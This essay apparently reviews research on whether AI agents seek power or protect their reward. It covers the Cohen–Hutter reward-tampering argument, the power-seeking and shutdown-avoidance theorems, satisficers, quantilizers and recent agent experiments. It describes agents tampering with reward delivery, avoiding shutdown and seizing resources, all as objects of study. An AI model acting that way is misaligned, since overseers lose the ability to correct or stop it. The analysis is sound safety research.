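| Discount factor γ | Return at h = 0.001 | Return at h = 0.0001 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 9.91 | 9.99 | 0.08 |
| 0.99 | 91.0 | 99.0 | 8.0 |
| 0.999 | 500 | 909 | 409 |

The agent may also be unsure what the reward is for. In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) analyse an idealised agent that must learn its goal from observation. If people send it a large reward when they are satisfied with the world, it may conclude that it was sending the reward that satisfied them. No observation can refute this, so the agent has an incentive to tamper with how its reward is delivered. Even a signal at its maximum could later fail, so control over it stays valuable. In an article for The Decoder, Cohen and Hutter conclude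 that deploying a sufficiently advanced agent of this kind would probably be incompatible with humanity's survival.

The argument applies only to an agent that can plan far enough ahead to foresee how its reward might fail, cares about future reward, and can reduce the risk with little effort. Protecting the reward must also remove more risk than it creates. For example, an agent that seizes a warehouse to guard ten paperclips may give people a reason to switch it off. The small game-playing agents in most experiments plan too little to meet these conditions, and researchers disagree about whether training makes agents care about reward at all.

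### Shorter horizons and costlier actions

As the table shows, discounting weakens the incentive to protect future reward, but only a discount factor of zero removes it. An agent that ignored later reward would be useless for any task that takes planning. Cohen and colleagues have concerns about myopia and four other proposed remedies: imitation learning, quantilization, risk aversion and inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a goal from people's behaviour.

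A deadline is more promising, because if the paperclips count only at the end of the day and nothing can change the result afterwards, the agent has no reason to guard them the next morning. The wording of the goal also matters. Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* describes an AI whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible. Gathering resources first would be irrational, because it would delay the milk. But this reasoning covers only the time before delivery. Afterwards, an agent that still cared whether the milk had arrived could start checking.

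A designer can also penalize the agent for acting. In the ten-paperclip example, a penalty slightly above 0.0009 is enough to prevent the first recount. For the agent that earns a point per step with γ at 0.99, the penalty would have to exceed 8 points, which could also deter a lot of useful work. Penalizing resets stopped Metoyer's agents from tampering with their capped reward. But Metoyer knew in advance which action to penalize, and a capable planner may find a way to protect its reward that its designers didn't anticipate.

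### Accepting what is good enough

The economist Herbert Simon observed that people often satisfice, meaning they settle for an answer that is good enough. A satisficing agent accepts any policy whose expected reward reaches a threshold.

If the threshold is 0.99, leaving the paperclips alone (which earns 0.999), recounting them (0.9999) and filling the warehouse with guards are all acceptable. A satisficing agent is indifferent between these plans. It has no incentive to recount, but none to rest either, so its behaviour again depends on how it breaks the tie. If it takes the first acceptable plan it finds, its choice depends on the order in which it searches. If it picks an acceptable plan at random, the chance that it protects its reward is the proportion of acceptable plans that are protective.

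This indifference lasts only while resting keeps the probability that the paperclips will survive above the satisficer's threshold of 0.99. If a thief lowers that probability to 0.98, the satisficer has to act, but it can choose any response that restores 0.99. With a threshold of 0.9995, it would have had to recount the paperclips even before the thief appeared.

A quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, limits how far an agent can depart from ordinary behaviour. It starts from a base distribution of actions, such as those a person might take, ranks them by expected reward and picks at random from the top fraction q. This makes no action more than 1/q times as likely as in the base distribution.

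Suppose one in 10,000 actions in the base distribution involves seizing the warehouse, and these actions rank above all others. A quantilizer that draws from the top 1 per cent seizes the warehouse 1 per cent of the time, whereas a maximiser always does. But over 100 independent decisions, the quantilizer has a 63 per cent chance of seizing it at least once, compared with 1 per cent for an agent that follows the base distribution.

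When all actions earn the same reward, a quantilizer that breaks ties at random follows the base distribution. This is an advantage over a satisficer, because the designer has chosen what happens in a tie. In language model training, the penalty for moving away from a reference model has the same effect.

### Why most reward functions favour open options

So far the agent has known what it was protecting. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, ask what a perfect maximiser would tend to do if we didn't know its reward function. They define the power of a state as the agent's average ability to collect reward from there, over many possible reward functions:

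POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V*(s) − R(s)]

V*(s) is the best return available from state s, R(s) is the reward for being there now, and E is the average over reward functions. If every state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, a dead end has a power of 1/2. A state where the agent can either stay or move to one other state and remain there has a power of 2/3, because the agent can choose the higher of two random rewards, which is 2/3 on average. Unlike with empowerment, the designers don't reward the agent for having this power.

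An agent that cares only about its long-run average reward must choose between two paths. The left path leads to permanent shutdown. The right path leads to a hall from which the agent can enter room A or room B and stay. Rewards of 1, 2 and 3 can be assigned to shutdown, A and B in six ways. Shutdown gets the 3 in only two of them, so the best policy is to go right in the other four.

The theorem generalises this count. Shuffling the values of any reward function among the states in every possible way gives a set of versions of it. If the final situations available on the right include a copy of those on the left, and the two sets do not overlap with each other or with any other option, then at least as many versions favour going right as going left. In many environments, shutdown is a single dead end and staying on leaves several options open, so most reward functions favour avoiding shutdown.

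"Most" here refers to shuffled versions of a reward function. If shutdown, A and B are all worth 1, shuffling changes nothing, so there is only one version. No version favours right or left, so the theorem's inequality reduces to 0 ≥ 0. Every policy is optimal, including going straight to shutdown.

Rewards with a cap that many outcomes reach are an intermediate case. Suppose there are ten final states, including shutdown, and nine of them earn 1 while the tenth earns 0. There are ten ways to assign these rewards. In nine of them, shutdown earns 1 and ties with other states, so the agent has a reason to avoid it only in the remaining one. Counting assignments this way makes shutdown look unattractive when rewards vary, but it makes the agent mostly indifferent to shutdown when nearly every outcome earns the maximum.

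Whether an agent with full reward keeps acting to protect it depends on how the designer treats shutdown. Turner and colleagues model shutdown as a state that gives its own reward forever, but in practice reward often stops when the agent does. A reward of 1 per step while the agent is running and nothing afterwards is not constant in the theorem's sense, and it gives the agent an incentive to keep running.

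The theorem also leaves much of an agent's short-term behaviour undetermined. It implies that a robot maximising average reward tends not to idle forever at one particular spot in a room, but the robot may well stop there for a while. The theorem covers only optimal policies in finite environments that the agent can fully observe. Turner and colleagues also note that designers usually try to specify a good reward function rather than choosing one by shuffling.

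*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) drops the requirement that the agent be optimal. It instead requires the decision procedure to be retargetable, which roughly means that changing its goal can redirect its choice. Many procedures that are far from optimal have this property. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) includes a related result for agents whose return is within a small margin of the maximum. That result concerns how much power such agents have in different states, and it doesn't show which of several acceptable policies a satisficer will choose.

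### Goals that training leaves open

Training narrows down the goals an agent can have, so a theorem about all reward functions may not apply to trained agents. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, therefore consider only goals for which the agent's behaviour in training was optimal. In CoinRun, where the coin was always at the end of the level, these goals include both reaching the coin and reaching the end.

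They then place the agent in a new situation, where it can shut down or continue and can't return to any state from its training. The agent's training didn't involve the rewards of these new states, so shuffling those rewards produces other goals that fit the training just as well. If a goal favours shutdown, swapping the reward for shutdown with the reward for a state the agent can revisit produces a goal that favours continuing. With n suitable states to swap, at least n/(n + 1) of the goals that favour one choice or the other lead the agent to avoid shutdown, which is 90 per cent for nine states and 99 per cent for 99.

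In this model, the agent receives the reward for shutdown only once but can collect the reward for another state repeatedly. The model also assumes that rewards are never negative and that the agent discounts the future only slightly. Under these assumptions, even a constant reward favours staying on if it is above zero, whereas in Turner and colleagues' model it leaves the agent indifferent. The effect of a capped reward on shutdown therefore depends on what the agent expects to receive after it stops.

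Krakovna and Kramar's strongest assumptions are that the agent learns a goal and that training picks this goal at random from the goals compatible with its training. In practice, training is more likely to produce some of these goals than others. Brown and Young could predict many of their agents' choices in unfamiliar mazes from the goals the agents had trained on, which would be impossible if the agents' preferences for new objects had been random.

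### Useful to have and worth pursuing

Philosophers have questioned whether an agent will seek power just because power would help it. Gallow accepts that being a billionaire would be useful but would not spend the time it takes to become one. The same reasoning applies to recounting the paperclips, since more certainty always helps but is worth pursuing only if the drawbacks are small enough. Some people reply that the drawbacks will be small for a superintelligent agent. Gallow answers that a drawback is something the agent doesn't want, so this reply assumes knowledge of the agent's desires.

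In *What power seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad also separates the claim that certain things would help an agent achieve its goals from the prediction that the agent will pursue them. In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin argues that Bostrom's reasoning first needs an account of what it means to promote a goal. The paperclip example assumes one such account, in which anything that makes success more likely promotes the goal.

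Gallow tests the prediction by drawing an agent's desires at random and working out what it would choose. In a single decision between two acts, each is equally likely to be the better one. Over a series of decisions, the agent is more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance, acts that preserve its desires, and acts that allow more choices later. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* disputes the bias toward preserving desires, arguing that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals.

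The third bias resembles Turner and colleagues' result, but Gallow shows that it need not favour survival. Suppose an agent can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and face the same choice again if it survives. Most possible plans begin with a round of roulette, so an agent with random desires will probably play.

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) defends a limited version of the prediction. Tarsney represents an agent's power as the set of probability distributions over outcomes that it can bring about. If an option enlarges this set in every direction, any agent that maximises expected utility will take it, and will accept a small enough risk to get it, unless the agent values all outcomes equally. Tarsney excludes such agents as having no goals, so the result also does not cover a fully constant reward.

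When options enlarge the set in different directions, the agent's choice depends on its goals. Tarsney's proof of this works with any number of outcomes above two. Take four, and let the agent choose between two abilities. It can rule out one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely, or it can raise the probability of one outcome to 1/2, leaving the others at 1/6 each. The table shows the expected utility of each ability for two agents:

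| Agent | Rule out one outcome | Favour one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: three outcomes worth 1, one worth 0 | 1 | 0.83 |
| Hard to please: one outcome worth 1, three worth 0 | 0.33 | 0.5 |

An agent whose reward reaches its cap in most outcomes benefits most from being able to prevent the few outcomes in which it would lose its reward. Security is therefore more useful to it than new abilities.

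Tarsney expects nearly absolute power to tempt most agents unless their prospects are already very good or they would have to give up a great deal to seek it. An agent with a capped reward may well have very good prospects already. If the cap is 1 point and the agent expects 0.999, complete control can add at most 0.001, so it should accept no more than a 0.1 per cent risk of ending up with nothing. An agent that expects 0.1 should accept a risk of up to 90 per cent. An agent at the cap therefore has little reason to gamble for power, though it may still take power that is safe and requires little sacrifice. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne similarly argue that an AI might want some power without wanting it enough to destroy humanity, much as states seek power without obliterating all their competitors.

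### Competence and ties

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, study when a fixed objective becomes dangerous as an agent gets more capable. They compare an agent that knows nothing with one that knows its environment perfectly and maximises a reward that only approximates what its designer values. For example, an untrained humanoid robot will probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless, while a superintelligent robot with an arbitrary reward would rearrange the world to maximise it.

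They prove a lower limit on how many bits of information about the designer's preferences a safe reward must contain:

bits ≥ (1/p) · KL(v ‖ b)

Here v is the lowest acceptable performance, and b, which is close to zero, measures how well things go when a capable agent maximises an arbitrary reward. KL is the divergence between two coin flips with probabilities v and b. The term p is the highest probability with which a capable agent could bring about any particular outcome, averaged over the environments it might face. If v is 0.5 and b is 0.01, the divergence is about 2.3 bits. If p is one in a million, the reward must then contain at least 2.3 million bits.

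The proof assumes that nothing can be inferred about the value of one outcome from the value of others. A second version assumes that the agent generalises perfectly among similar outcomes. Marklund and colleagues expect such generalisation to help little, because an agent that cannot reach one outcome usually cannot reach similar ones either.

When outcomes tie, as they can when reward is saturated, the paper's model chooses among them by a fixed ordering unrelated to the designer's preferences. A constant reward contains no information about those preferences either, so by the paper's definitions it can do no better than the best arbitrary reward. The agent would competently bring about whichever attainable outcome came first in the ordering. If it instead broke the tie by moving its joints at random, it would fall over. An indifferent agent can therefore be harmless or catastrophic, depending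 on whether it breaks ties among actions or among outcomes.

Marklund and colleagues also prove that limiting optimisation can help. They penalise the agent for moving away from a base distribution of uninformed policies, and show that, under a mild condition, some combination of reward and penalty strength does better than the base distribution, however little information the designer can supply. With a constant reward, only the penalty has any effect, so the agent follows the base distribution, as a quantilizer would. They leave open when it is safe to train a system for a limited time and then run it with fixed weights, as developers do with most AI systems.

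### What recent agents did with a chance to secure more

Experiments from 2025 and 2026 on agents that were idle or had finished their tasks provide only indirect evidence on these arguments. None of Szeider's language models asked their operator for more abilities, though they could have. The OpenLife agents earned money and Ji and colleagues' agents gathered materials, but in both cases the designers had given them a reason to.

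Confusion remains the simpler explanation for the repeated operations in *OptionWorld*, although they look most like the recounting of paperclips. An agent trying to remove its last doubt would do better to check the confirmation it already had than to submit a second request.

A direct test would give an agent a task it always completes, add a known risk of losing the reward, and offer protection in exchange for varying numbers of points. If the reward is 1 point and protection cuts the risk from 0.001 to 0.0001, a maximiser would give up less than 0.0009 points for protection but refuse to give up more. An agent with a habit of gathering resources would respond less to the number of points required, and might choose protection even when the risk was zero. A satisficer with a threshold of 0.99 could accept or refuse protection, so the experimenter would also need to raise the risk until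 the expected reward from doing nothing fell below the threshold.

In Metoyer's experiments, most of the trained agents kept paying for resets at a price where the best policy on a simplified grid paid only once. This suggests that trained agents might not respond to price quite as a reward maximiser would, although the experiments tested tampering rather than protection.
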